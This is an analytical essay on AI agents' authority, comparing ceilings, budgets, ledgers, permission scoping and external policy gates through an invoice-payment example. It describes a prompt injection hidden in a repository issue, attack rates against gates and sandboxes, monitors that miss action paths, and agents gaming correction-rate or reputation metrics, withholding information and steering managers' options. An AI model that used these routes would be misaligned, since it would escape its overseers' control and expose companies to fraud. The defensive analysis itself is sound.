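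Evidence about performance can still help keep authority away from an agent that would handle it badly by accident. This evidence can be fairly weak, because an agent that fakes its record can at worst reach a ceiling the user has already accepted. For example, the accounts-payable agent claims, based on a log of its own drafts, that reviewers alter only one payment in 500. Under this model, that claim might justify letting the agent use more of the authority it has already been granted, but it could never justify granting more.

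### The invoice agent under a ceiling

Suppose the finance manager's original grant had set a ceiling that let the agent only read invoices, read the supplier file, and draft payments for a reviewer to release. Its transition envelope, the set of workflow changes the grant permits, would include new invoice formats and improved prompts, but not new tools or changes to the approval rules.

The agent's first proposal, to correct supplier records itself, includes an effect outside B. The formula removes that effect, so the clerk still corrects the records. This is safer for the company, but the delays that prompted the proposal continue.

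The proposal to release payments under €2,000 without review requires no new permission, so the formula has nothing to remove. Two other parts of the model should respond. Once the change takes effect, drafting a €1,900 payment sends money, so the monitor should treat the draft as a payment, which is not in B. The monitor should also suspend the grant, because the company has changed its approval policy and the envelope doesn't allow that kind of change. Both responses depend on the monitor detecting a change made in the payment system, not in the agent. If it misses the change, it will be in the same position as the coding agent's monitor and will keep allowing "drafts" that send money.

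The third proposal lets the agent decide which invoices are exceptions, which gives it control over a safeguard. Zhang and Zhang give this as a reason an old grant may no longer be valid, and their remedy is to stop and require an update from outside the agent. Whether the monitor checks the fourth proposal depends on which effects the company listed as protected. If the list covers payments and supplier records but not the staff handbook, the agent can rewrite the reviewers' instructions without a check.

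So the model would stop the first change outright and could stop the other three if the company had described its process well enough. But any proposal the monitor refuses goes back to the finance manager, who can issue a new grant and who accepted all four proposals the first time. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because its bound is the union of every ceiling the user has issued. Once one grant covers changing bank details and another covers releasing small payments, the agent can divert money while staying within that bound. The rule that each action must fit a single grant doesn't prevent this either, since changing an account and paying it are two actions.

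### A limit across grants and copies

The company therefore needs a limit that the person who runs the process can't raise. In the scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, an agent's owner sets one limit and the organisation's security function sets a ceiling above it. The ceiling includes rules about combinations, one of which forbids an agent from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside in the same session. Anything the agent had earlier in the session still counts.

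This is the right kind of rule for the invoice problem, but taken strictly, it might bar even the original agent, which reads strangers' invoices, looks up bank details and writes to a payment queue. It also applies only within a session, so, like permissions issued task by task, it wouldn't stop an agent from changing a bank account in one session and drafting the payment in another.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a limit that lasts longer. They study self-modifying agents, which change their own instructions, memory, tools or code after deployment and may also split into several versions. If an agent may spend 100 units and produces two successors that pass the same checks it did, a system that judges them one at a time gives each the full 100, so together they can spend 200. Zhang and Zhang do not solve this problem.

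Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside all the agents. When one version replaces another, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at once. When an agent splits, its successors divide what remains of its budget. Restoring an earlier version creates a new entry in the ledger but does not restore money already spent. If someone revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant loses any authority that depended on it, even a descendant that was offline at the time and tries to act later. No version can certify itself, and approvals from parties under its control don't count.

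A fixed limit applies to the whole population of agents and stays in force even when someone issues an entirely new grant. It can include rules against combining certain powers. For the manufacturer, such a rule could forbid any agent or group of related agents from both changing bank details and releasing payments, whatever grants the finance manager signs. Zhu and Wang's prototype, which enforces budgets and keeps two active versions from holding the same permission, made the intended decision in all 32 test cases under two different implementations. The tests didn't cover general rules about forbidden combinations, which matter most for workflow redesign.

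A fixed limit can still let an agent improve its own tools. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which agents write new programs and add them to their own toolkits. Each program has to declare what kinds of access it uses, and a type checker (software that tests code against its declarations before it runs) rejects a program that uses anything else. The system then offers the program to the agent only if the agent already has that access. An agent that keeps reading hundreds of files one by one can write a program that reads them all in one go, but the program can't open a file that the agent couldn't.

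No agent in L3M can issue a grant to itself, and the authority an agent passes to its helpers provably stays within the limits set by the original grant. Like Zhang and Zhang's proof, this one does not cover what happens once a person issues a new grant.

### Testing a gate outside the model

Proofs of this kind don't show how well a boundary holds on a real computer, where commands can take many forms and files can change between approval and use. Jing built a working version with four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program that uses 17 rules and no language model. It allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person, and denies it if the person doesn't reply. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log.

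An approval in this system applies to one exact file and works once. The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. One early version let an agent reuse an old approval. Another checked only the description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval and then substitute a different file. In a trial with real files, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy. After the repair, none of the seven ran. With the executor's check, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering after approval, up from 61.3%.

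Eisenach and colleagues use the same method for build scripts, where a person's approval lapses as soon as anyone edits the script. A company could apply it to written procedures too. The finance manager would then approve one exact text of the reviewers' instructions, and the agent's later changes would not take effect until someone approved them.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases, including ordinary work, dangerous operations (both open and disguised), tampering with approvals, and deliberate faults such as a missing rule file. The main result concerns 117 disguised operations that were capable of running.

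| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox, an operating system feature that confines where a program may write, accounts for 27 of the 106 attacks that the full set-up stopped, or about a quarter. The gate's rules missed these because the same dangerous operation can be worded in many ways, whereas the sandbox acts on the operation itself. This supports the argument for enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect. It also means that separating the four roles explains only part of the set-up's success.

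The drawback was that six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) were refused, none of them by the gate. The sandbox confined the agent to a smaller area than the gate's rules allowed, so it blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. A company could presumably avoid many of these refusals by making the two areas match.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect. That is almost the same rate, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the permitted area, a real escape that the simulation had treated as impossible. The tests also used a single computer and left out collusion between agents, which could bring back self-approval even when roles are separate. The tests are good evidence that a gate outside the model works far better than an instruction inside it, but much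 weaker evidence for any particular success rate.

### Narrowing permissions to each task

Like any fixed set of permissions, a ceiling that covers a whole role is too broad for most single tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much a second, narrower limit adds. The test material was 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments, each labelled with the fewest permissions it needs out of a list of 15. An agent receives a permission only if three layers agree:

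- a fixed ceiling for its department;
- a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs;
- rules against risky pairs, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web.

Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest, and compared each set-up with one that gives every task all 15 permissions. On 100 tasks that the classifier had not seen in training, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted risk. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Few companies grant every permission to everyone, so this baseline inflates both figures, but the classifier also removed 78.3% of the risk that remained under the department ceilings. The classifier has only about 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet it roughly matched a much larger commercial model. A monitor evidently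 doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it limits, at least for this job.

But 23 of the 100 tasks lost a permission they needed, and the measure counts those mistaken removals as reductions in risk. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions being correct). No version met both.

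All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier behaves under attack. Noyan concedes that it would grant too much authority if someone tampered with the task description. That is a serious weakness when the agent redesigns the workflow, because the agent may then write the descriptions. By Zhang and Zhang's reasoning, a description the agent can write is evidence the agent can produce. Such a description may be used to allocate authority below the department ceiling, but only the ceiling and the fixed rules guarantee a limit on a compromised agent. The rules against risky pairs add little protection. With the classifier out of action, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

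### Misuse beneath the ceiling

An agent can do considerable harm without exceeding its grant. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the model, and promise only to confine the damage to what the grant allows. If a person gives one agent access to both private source code and any site on the internet, their system allows the combination. Zhang and Zhang's theorem has the same gap because it bounds effects individually. An agent can still read a secret under one grant and send a message containing it under another.

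The accounts-payable agent could misuse even its original three powers, for instance by drafting payments on forged invoices for a tired reviewer to release. A spending limit like the one in Zhu and Wang's ledger would cap the loss but not prevent it. Repeated workflow redesign raises both of the main unsolved problems that Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) identified in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources: enforcing limits at the moment of action, and limiting the combined effect of permitted actions.

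### Actions that escape the monitor

The argument also depends on every protected action passing through the monitor, and developers can easily believe they have achieved this when they haven't. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls, reported that the system checked all 123 paths from agents to the rest of the machine. The author later withdrew this claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that, in the five widely used agent frameworks that can pause for approval, another action could run while an approval was pending. An external gate closed this gap only where every action went through it.

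Better engineering can close gaps of this kind, but it can't close the gap that arises when an agent acts through people. When a reviewer releases a payment on the agent's instructions, the monitor records only an action that the reviewer was authorised to take. Zhang and Zhang define authority as the effects that the surrounding system permits on the user's behalf, and by that definition the agent has exercised none. By the wider definition that the case of Alice and Bob illustrated, the monitor misses a large part of the agent's authority.

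### Who sets the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang also offer no general method for choosing B, and leave the choice to product defaults, company policy or the rules of the task. If B is too high, the guarantee is of little use, and if B is too low, the limit interrupts useful work.

A company would naturally set the limit by asking what the process needs, and the agent with the event log may well have the best information about that. The agent could report, accurately, that handling invoices efficiently requires the power to correct supplier records. If a manager set the limit from that report, it would allow the first step of the invoice example, and the monitor would be enforcing a limit that the agent had in effect chosen.

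It would be safer to base the limit on the harm it is meant to prevent. An accountant doesn't need to know how many invoices arrive each month, or how long they wait, to say that no one party should both change a bank account's details and send payments to it. The company could list a few such combinations before the agent begins its analysis, and put someone other than the process owner in charge of the list. The agent's account of what the process needs would then affect only what the company decides within the limit. Zhang and Zhang restrict all evidence an agent produces to this role.

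A ceiling set in this way will sometimes block a change that would have saved money, and managers will want to raise it. Lowering it again is likely to be harder, so a ceiling raised to get through a busy quarter may well stay raised. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those works contained methods for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them during use or letting them expire.

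## The case for letting authority change with need and performance

In the invoice example, a ceiling on the agent's authority that lets only the clerk change supplier records leaves about 360 invoices a month waiting for a correction. Advocates of flexible authority think such limits waste most of the benefit of using agents.

Dumas and colleagues argue from the history of earlier technologies. Companies that adopted a new tool without changing how they worked made modest gains. Client-server computing and the early internet brought larger gains once firms redesigned the work around them, for instance by recording each piece of data only once or letting customers serve themselves online. If agents follow the same pattern, a company that confines its agent to the clerk's and reviewers' old steps will miss most of the benefit.

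A fixed limit is also a guess about future conditions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows from contingency theory, a school of management research which holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere. On this view, rigid checks suit stable work, while uncertain work needs people who step in as problems arise. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that a fixed grant of authority can be too generous as well as too tight. If a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and then lets it trade alone, a severe disruption can make that authority inappropriate even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari would then limit the agent to smaller positions, require human approval for its trades, or let it only recommend them. The agent would regain authority when new evidence supports it, but never beyond a ceiling that the person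 in charge has declared.

### Frames, adaptation and evolution

The fullest statement of this view for business processes is a research manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues, a group of 18 researchers from universities and companies including IBM, SAP and Meta. It came out of *AUTOBIZ*, a week-long seminar in May 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

The manifesto's central idea is the frame, the set of rules, restrictions and regulations that an agent must stay within. Inside the frame, the agent decides for itself. For example, a conventional procedure for rejecting a late student assignment might tell the agent to look up the student's name, record it in a database and send an email. A frame could instead only forbid deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, and leave the rest to the agent. Frames can also include firm rules, such as spending limits or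 a requirement that two people approve a purchase, and the manifesto lists segregation of duties among the things they cover. Frames may also change over time.

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can modify its work. Adaptation changes one case to deal with something unforeseen and leaves the process as it was. Evolution is a lasting change to the process that affects future cases. In an earlier workshop paper, *Toward Self-Modifying Autonomous Business Process Systems*, some of the same researchers (Elyasaf, Metzger and colleagues) give the example of a warehouse robot that breaks down at Christmas. Other robots steer around it and take over its order, which is adaptation. Engineers then notice that robots tend to fail after about 1,000 picks and introduce an inspection every 900, which is evolution. Here people write the new rule, but Elyasaf and colleagues expect that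 an advanced system could learn the pattern and introduce the rule itself. Their highest level of autonomy includes changing policies, goals and roles with minimal human oversight, and they place most current systems below it.

The step from adaptation to evolution matters most for an agent's authority. In the manifesto, adaptations that prove consistently effective become candidates for incorporation into the process model "and hence into the agent's frame". An exception can thus become a standing permission. In the invoice example, if the clerk is ill, the finance manager might let the agent correct one supplier's record so that an urgent payment goes out on time. After 30 such cases, the log shows that the adaptation works, and the obvious improvement is to let the agent correct records routinely, even though none of those cases tested it against a forged invoice.

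Calvanese and colleagues take the governance of self-modification seriously, but they mostly list research problems. They suggest that an agent should return control to a person when its confidence is too low, and that it should support a proposed change with an explanation or a simulation of the expected results. They leave open when and how a person must validate a change. They also ask how agents could judge whether their own changes worked if people no longer routinely check the outcomes, and who is liable when an agent's behaviour has drifted far from its original design. An auditor would worry about the manifesto's proposal that agents learn over time which parts of the frame are useful and which they might give less priority, provided that safety, governance and company policy don't suffer. Calvanese and colleagues don't explain who would decide whether that condition holds, though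 they do warn that overly rigid guardrails limit an agent's ability to adapt.

A working system can set tighter limits on what an agent may change about itself. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that reviews its finished sessions and proposes new skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for recurring tasks. The assistant can change only its profile of the user, its memory and its skills. The model, the tools and the improvement procedure stay fixed, so it cannot give itself a new tool. In the public release, a skill changes only after the user confirms it. But a new skill can use an existing tool for a new purpose, and the user has to notice when it does.

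### Authority as a reward for performance

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes basing an agent's permissions partly on its reputation. That reputation is a verifiable history of its work, including whether it completed its tasks and respected their constraints. For routine, low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could hold standing permissions because it belongs to the organisation, has a current safety certificate or has a reputation score above a threshold. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, permissions would last only as long as the task and might also need a person's approval. Agents with a poor reputation would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a good one would work with little intervention. If an agent's score fell suddenly, the system would cancel its active credentials and those of any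 agents it had delegated to.

These rules depend heavily on how a company classifies its tasks. A €1,900 supplier payment looks routine because the company makes thousands of them, but it is hard to recover if it goes to a fraudster. The DeepMind researchers say irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, need stricter control. They also warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy work, and suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills. An agent that designs the workflow can improve its record more subtly, by writing a rule that sends difficult invoices to people, and that rule may be sensible.

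Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a precise rule for promotion. Their agent moves through four stages for each skill, from watching to drafting to acting alone. The measure is the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a review period that a person had to correct. The agent advances only if

- ρ is lower than it was three periods earlier;
- ρ is below a fixed threshold;
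- enough outputs pass an automatic quality test, where a validated one exists;
- a person authorises the promotion.

Agents are demoted automatically when quality falls. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, so they recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The accounts-payable agent could also lower its correction rate by instructing reviewers to compare a new bank account with the supplier file, which the agent has edited. Reviewers would find fewer discrepancies than if they checked the signed contract, so the agent's record would improve even though its work had not.

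*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes letting agents revise the playbooks they work from but never the field that records how far the company trusts them with a skill. This prevents agents from changing their trust level directly, but they can still affect the evidence used to set it, because a revised playbook can change what counts as a good result.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation that withdrawing authority is difficult too. Its rule combines trust, stability and risk into one score and assigns the agent one of six levels of authority. The level rises only after three good readings in a row but falls at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. When 100 simulated agents deteriorated abruptly, the rule reacted in the same time step, two steps sooner than a rule that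 waited for repeated readings before raising or lowering authority. But when the same deterioration was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the rule lowered the authority of no more than four agents in 100. On average, agents held too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps in that phase, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. A cut-off that responds to sudden drops in reputation could miss gradual decline in the same way. The simulation has only one synthetic design, but the failure follows directly from the rule, and a company should expect slow decline from an agent whose surroundings change one approved redesign at a time.

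### Putting a price on authority

Parkinson and colleagues base authority on present need instead of past performance. In their scheme, elastic least privilege, an agent normally holds very little authority. It temporarily gets more when a task requires it, and each increase draws on a budget.

Security researchers first proposed budgets of this kind for people. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested measuring access to secrets in risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Later schemes let employees buy and sell tokens, or charged them for using powerful roles. The most complete scheme, budget-aware role-based access control (2012–13), set an infinite price on any role that would break segregation of duties. These schemes were demanding for employees,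 who had to weigh a price before each decision. Employees might also spend whatever was left before their budget expired. Parkinson and colleagues think prices suit agents better, because an agent can compare the price of every possible action without getting tired.

The scheme has three layers. In the researchers' worked example, a coding assistant serves a user who maintains one public code repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones.

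| Layer | Who controls it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: what the agent holds at no cost | The owner approves changes | Read the issues (reported problems) in the two public repositories |
| Envelope: what the agent may borrow | The owner | Read and write code in all 50 repositories; propose changes to them |
| Ceiling: what the agent may never hold | The organisation's security function | Deletion; administrative changes; untrusted input, private data and a way to send or change things, all in one session |

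Everything above the baseline comes as a lease. Each power has a weight w, for which Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease can last at most 60/w minutes, so the agent may borrow a read for an hour and a write for 20 minutes. While it holds the leases, it pays a cost per minute of

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for each borrowed power. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

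s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. With one of three forbidden properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive:

h = 1 + λ × (the sum of 2^(−m/T) over all earlier requests)

where m is the number of minutes since each earlier request. In the example λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so a single request adds 0.25 to the next one's factor at first and half as much after half an hour.

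The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If it runs out, the agent loses every power it has borrowed. The agent can return a power early to stop the charge. Requests that the budget can't support go to the owner, who may grant extra credit for that purpose only.

### The coding assistant's two tasks

At minute 40 the user asks the assistant to repair a failing build in the public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute, because the baseline already includes untrusted input. Reading and writing together would use 12, because writing to a public repository adds a second forbidden property and raises s to 3. A careful assistant first reads the code to find the fault, requests write access at minute 46, and returns both powers at minute 52. The repeated request raises the rate for those last six minutes from 12 to 14 units a minute, so the repair uses 93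 units in total. Borrowing both powers for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

At minute 90 the assistant starts a new session to summarise issues in the other public repository. One issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92 the assistant requests one private repository a minute. It now has both untrusted input and private data, so s is 3. As h rises from 1.16 for the first request to 2.97 for the eighth, the total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. At minute 96 the assistant tries to propose a change to the public repository, which would publish the code, but the ceiling blocks the proposal.

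By minute 100, the assistant doesn't have enough budget left to add a ninth repository. The owner receives one request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task is only to summarise some issues. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories, after holding each for between 11 and 18 minutes. It tries to publish again at minute 125 but fails because it has already read private data in that session.

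The ceiling prevented the leak in this example, while the budget only limited how much private code the assistant could read and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a budget limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and produced the example with a short simulation. They have not tested the scheme in deployment and don't yet know whether agents would respond to the prices.

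### How an agent can create its own need

Leases cover what an agent needs during a task. For recurring needs, Parkinson and colleagues add a slower process that can change the agent's baseline of permanent powers. If an agent has borrowed the same power in a large enough share of its recent tasks, an audit sends the owner a proposal to make that power permanent. Unused powers in the baseline become candidates for removal. This seems a fair way to match permissions to work as long as the agent doesn't influence what the work requires, but an agent that designs the workflow also creates the demand that justifies a higher baseline.

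The invoice example illustrates this with a few more invented settings. The audit proposes a higher baseline if the agent has borrowed a power in at least half of its last 100 tasks. The envelope lets the agent borrow the power to edit supplier records. The company has listed no forbidden combinations, so s is 1, and the other values are the same as in the coding example.

At first, each invoice is a separate task. The agent temporarily gets permission to edit 9% of them, well under half, so the baseline doesn't change. The budget doesn't limit these edits either, because each correction uses about 8 units and the budget refills by 140 units in the roughly 28 working minutes between corrections.

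The agent then proposes to handle invoices in batches of ten, a common way to save effort, so each batch now counts as one task. If the mismatches fall at random, the chance that a batch contains at least one is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. The agent corrects as many records as before, but the audit now flags the power for addition to the baseline. The finance manager sees that the agent uses the power in most of its tasks and approves the addition.

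Next comes the proposal to release payments under €2,000 without review. Suppose the manager widens the envelope so that the agent borrows the power to release them. Small payments make up 70% of invoices, so practically every batch contains one, and after 100 batches, or about a week, the audit proposes a second addition. (In the original version of the example, the payment system releases the agent's drafts automatically. The agent would then never have to borrow the power, and the scheme would charge nothing for it.)

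Finally, the agent temporarily gains the power to clear invoices that the exception rules have flagged. Suppose the rules flag 8% of invoices, half of those only because the agent recently corrected the supplier's bank details. At that rate, 57% of batches contain at least one flagged invoice. Without the flags caused by the agent's corrections, only 34% would, and the audit would not result in a proposal.

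| Workflow | Power the agent borrows | Share of tasks that use it | Does the audit propose a higher baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice per task | Edit supplier records | 9% | No |
| Ten invoices per task | Edit supplier records | 61% | Yes |
| Agent releases small payments | Release payments under €2,000 | Over 99% | Yes |
| Agent clears exceptions | Clear a flagged invoice | 57% | Yes |

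Once a power enters the baseline, it no longer counts against the budget, so the whole budget is available for the next one. The agent also uses each power every day, so the audit never gives a reason to remove one. This can happen even though every figure in the log is accurate and the agent isn't trying to gain power. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that frequent use is evidence of need but doesn't show that it is safe to hold a power permanently, and that reasonable additions can add up to too much authority.

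### Owner approval, expiry and an outside ceiling

Defenders of flexible authority can reply that the baseline rises only if the owner approves the audit's proposal. This is a weak safeguard if owners approve nearly everything, as they tend to, but a company can at least give the owner a better measure of need. If the demand for corrections is counted per invoice, it stays at 9% however the agent groups its work. The owner could also ask what the figure would be under the old workflow, to see which flags the agent caused.

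Expiry helps too, but only leases expire in Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, so a company would have to give additions to the baseline an end date as well. Shajari offers a good reason to end some of them early. He distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions, and he doesn't assume that an agent's authority survives a change to the agent. The same reasoning applies to a change in the workflow. Reviewers altered only one payment in 500 while a clerk was confirming new bank accounts by telephone. Once the agent has taken over the clerk's work, that figure no longer describes the process, and any authority based on it should lapse until someone measures the rate again.

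The ceiling is the strongest part of the reply, because no amount of demand can raise it. Suppose the security function forbids one agent from both changing bank details in supplier records and releasing payments. Once the power to edit those records is part of the agent's baseline, the agent holds it in every later session. The system will then refuse to let the agent release even a €10 payment, whatever its budget and however often it asks. But if the agent only borrows the power to edit, it could change bank details in one session and release payments in another, because the ceiling applies to one session at a time. To close that gap, the company would need something like Zhu and Wang's ledger. It would also need to keep the finance manager from editing the list of forbidden pairs, because Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees don't cover misuse by whoever sets the ceiling.

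Such a ceiling makes flexible authority much less dangerous, and a company can adjust the agent's authority below it according to need and performance. Yet the prices still depend only on operations on resources. If the agent borrowed write access to the staff handbook for 20 minutes, it would pay 60 units whether it corrected a spelling mistake or told reviewers to stop checking the signed contract.

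## The case that control of procedures matters more than permissions

A company could set the accounts-payable agent's permissions on the first day, never add to them, and still lose control of its payments. Suppose the agent has only its three original permissions, and the company asks it to keep the staff instructions up to date. To clear the backlog of mismatches, the agent tells the clerk to update the supplier file with bank details from the latest invoice. As in the original example, it also tells reviewers to check payments against that file. A forged invoice will now put a false account number into the file, and a reviewer will release the payment. The clerk and the reviewer will both have acted within their permissions, and the agent's permissions will not have changed.

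People who hold the fourth view think this case matters most, because reviewers who check permissions find nothing wrong. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) makes the similar but narrower point that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still decide who else gets it.

A procedure is weaker than a permission in one respect, since people may not follow it. A clerk, for example, might keep telephoning suppliers out of habit after the procedure changes. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) adopts the sociologist Max Weber's idea that control over people is the probability that they will obey, which a formal right to give orders doesn't guarantee. The agent's authority therefore depends on how readily managers accept its instructions and how faithfully staff follow them.

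### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. For this reason, top executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

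In their model, a manager and a subordinate can carry out one project from a list, or none. All the projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each then makes an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A manager who knows the options picks the best one for the company. If only the subordinate knows them, the manager accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing without information would be worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate, who has no formal authority at all, in effect decides with probability

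(1 − E)e

The outcome for the company depends on how far the two parties' interests coincide. Let B be the profit from the manager's favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that the company gets on average when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. Leaving out the cost of the manager's effort, the expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that theories like this one largely predate modern AI, so putting an agent in the subordinate's place extends the model.

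### A manager who loses touch with the process

Suppose the finance manager in the invoice example initially knows the consequences of each possible change with probability E = 0.8. A year after the agent's first redesign, the manager has seen only summaries, and E has fallen to 0.4. Once the clerk has left and nobody remembers the old steps, E is 0.1. The agent reads the whole event log, so its own probability, e, is 0.9 throughout. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows Aghion and Tirole's model.

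| Manager's knowledge (E) | Manager decides | Agent decides | No change | Profit if α = 0.9 | Profit if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 96% of B | 85% of B |
| 0.4 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 89% of B | 56% of B |
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 83% of B | 34% of B |

The agent's real authority grows four and a half times, although it knows no more than before and the manager still signs every change. If the agent and the manager share most of their interests, the company loses 13% of B, and the time the manager saves may well be worth that loss. If they share few interests, the company loses about half of B.

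The same formulas give the value of the manager's sign-off, which is the right to overrule the agent. If the manager gave up that right while both went on knowing as much as before, the company would lose E × e × (1 − α) × B, because the right matters only when both know the options and disagree. As E falls from 0.8 to 0.1, this amount falls by seven-eighths, whatever α is, even though the sign-off is still in the procedure.

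Aghion and Tirole also explain why a manager might choose to let their knowledge fade. The benefit of learning a little more is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.9 and the agent improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9, this falls from 0.55B to 0.19B, so a manager with a capable and trustworthy agent is right to study the process less. But if the trust is mistaken and α is really 0.3, the figure is 0.73B, and the manager is learning far too little. The model rules out this mistake by assuming the manager knows α from the start. A real manager has to judge α from results, which requires understanding the process.

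### Interests without ambition

*The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an agent has no wish to gather power for itself and pursues whatever objective someone configured, but that such an agent is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this account, the finance manager's authority has moved to the people who configured the invoice-reading agent, perhaps in the IT department or at the vendor.

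This is partly right. A low α doesn't require ambition. An agent told to cut waiting times serves the company well when invoices are waiting only because staff process them in batches, but not when they are waiting for a telephone call that stops fraud. So α varies with the kind of change, and a manager with limited time should focus on changes that affect checks. But I.T. staff who chose "reduce delays" as the objective probably never knew about the telephone calls, so nobody really decided to end them.

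An agent with real ambition would make things worse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share information that makes it easier for the manager to learn about the projects. Let β be the fraction of its best outcome that the subordinate gets when the manager's favourite project goes ahead. The subordinate gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. A subordinate with e = 0.9 would therefore keep quiet unless the manager's favourite gave it more than 90% of its best outcome. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to a strategic AI, which might have reason to withhold information a person would need to use its off switch. An agent can also leave a manager uninformed without any motive, as the accounts-payable agent did when it reported on a log that held no record of the calls.

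### Power from information and routine

In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic asked how people near the bottom of organisations, such as secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, come to have power that their position doesn't give them. He traced it to control over access to people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning the facilities and resources that others need. They can also gain power by having a central place in the organisation, being there a long time, being hard to replace, and putting effort into work that others neglect.

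Much of this fits the accounts-payable agent. Every invoice passes through it, it produces the figures the manager sees, and it offers to keep the instructions current, a dull job that managers are glad to hand over. Replaceability fits least well, because a company can switch vendors more easily than it can replace a clerk who has been there for 20 years, provided someone other than the agent still understands the procedures.

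Controlling information includes controlling which options managers see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. When the agent first offered to correct supplier records, the finance manager compared a three-day wait with no wait. Asking the clerk to handle mismatches the day they arrived might have removed most of the delay and kept the telephone calls, but nobody suggested this to the manager.

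### Prompts as process definitions

Companies have traditionally kept the logic of a process in diagrams and business rules. When agents share the work with people, prompts, the written instructions a language model receives, also matter. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts increasingly serve as "de-facto process definitions" and that companies should specify, version and manage them as strictly as process models. Otherwise a new prompt can change how the work is done while the official diagram stays the same. An agent that is allowed to edit a helper's prompt can therefore redesign a process without submitting anything that looks like a redesign.

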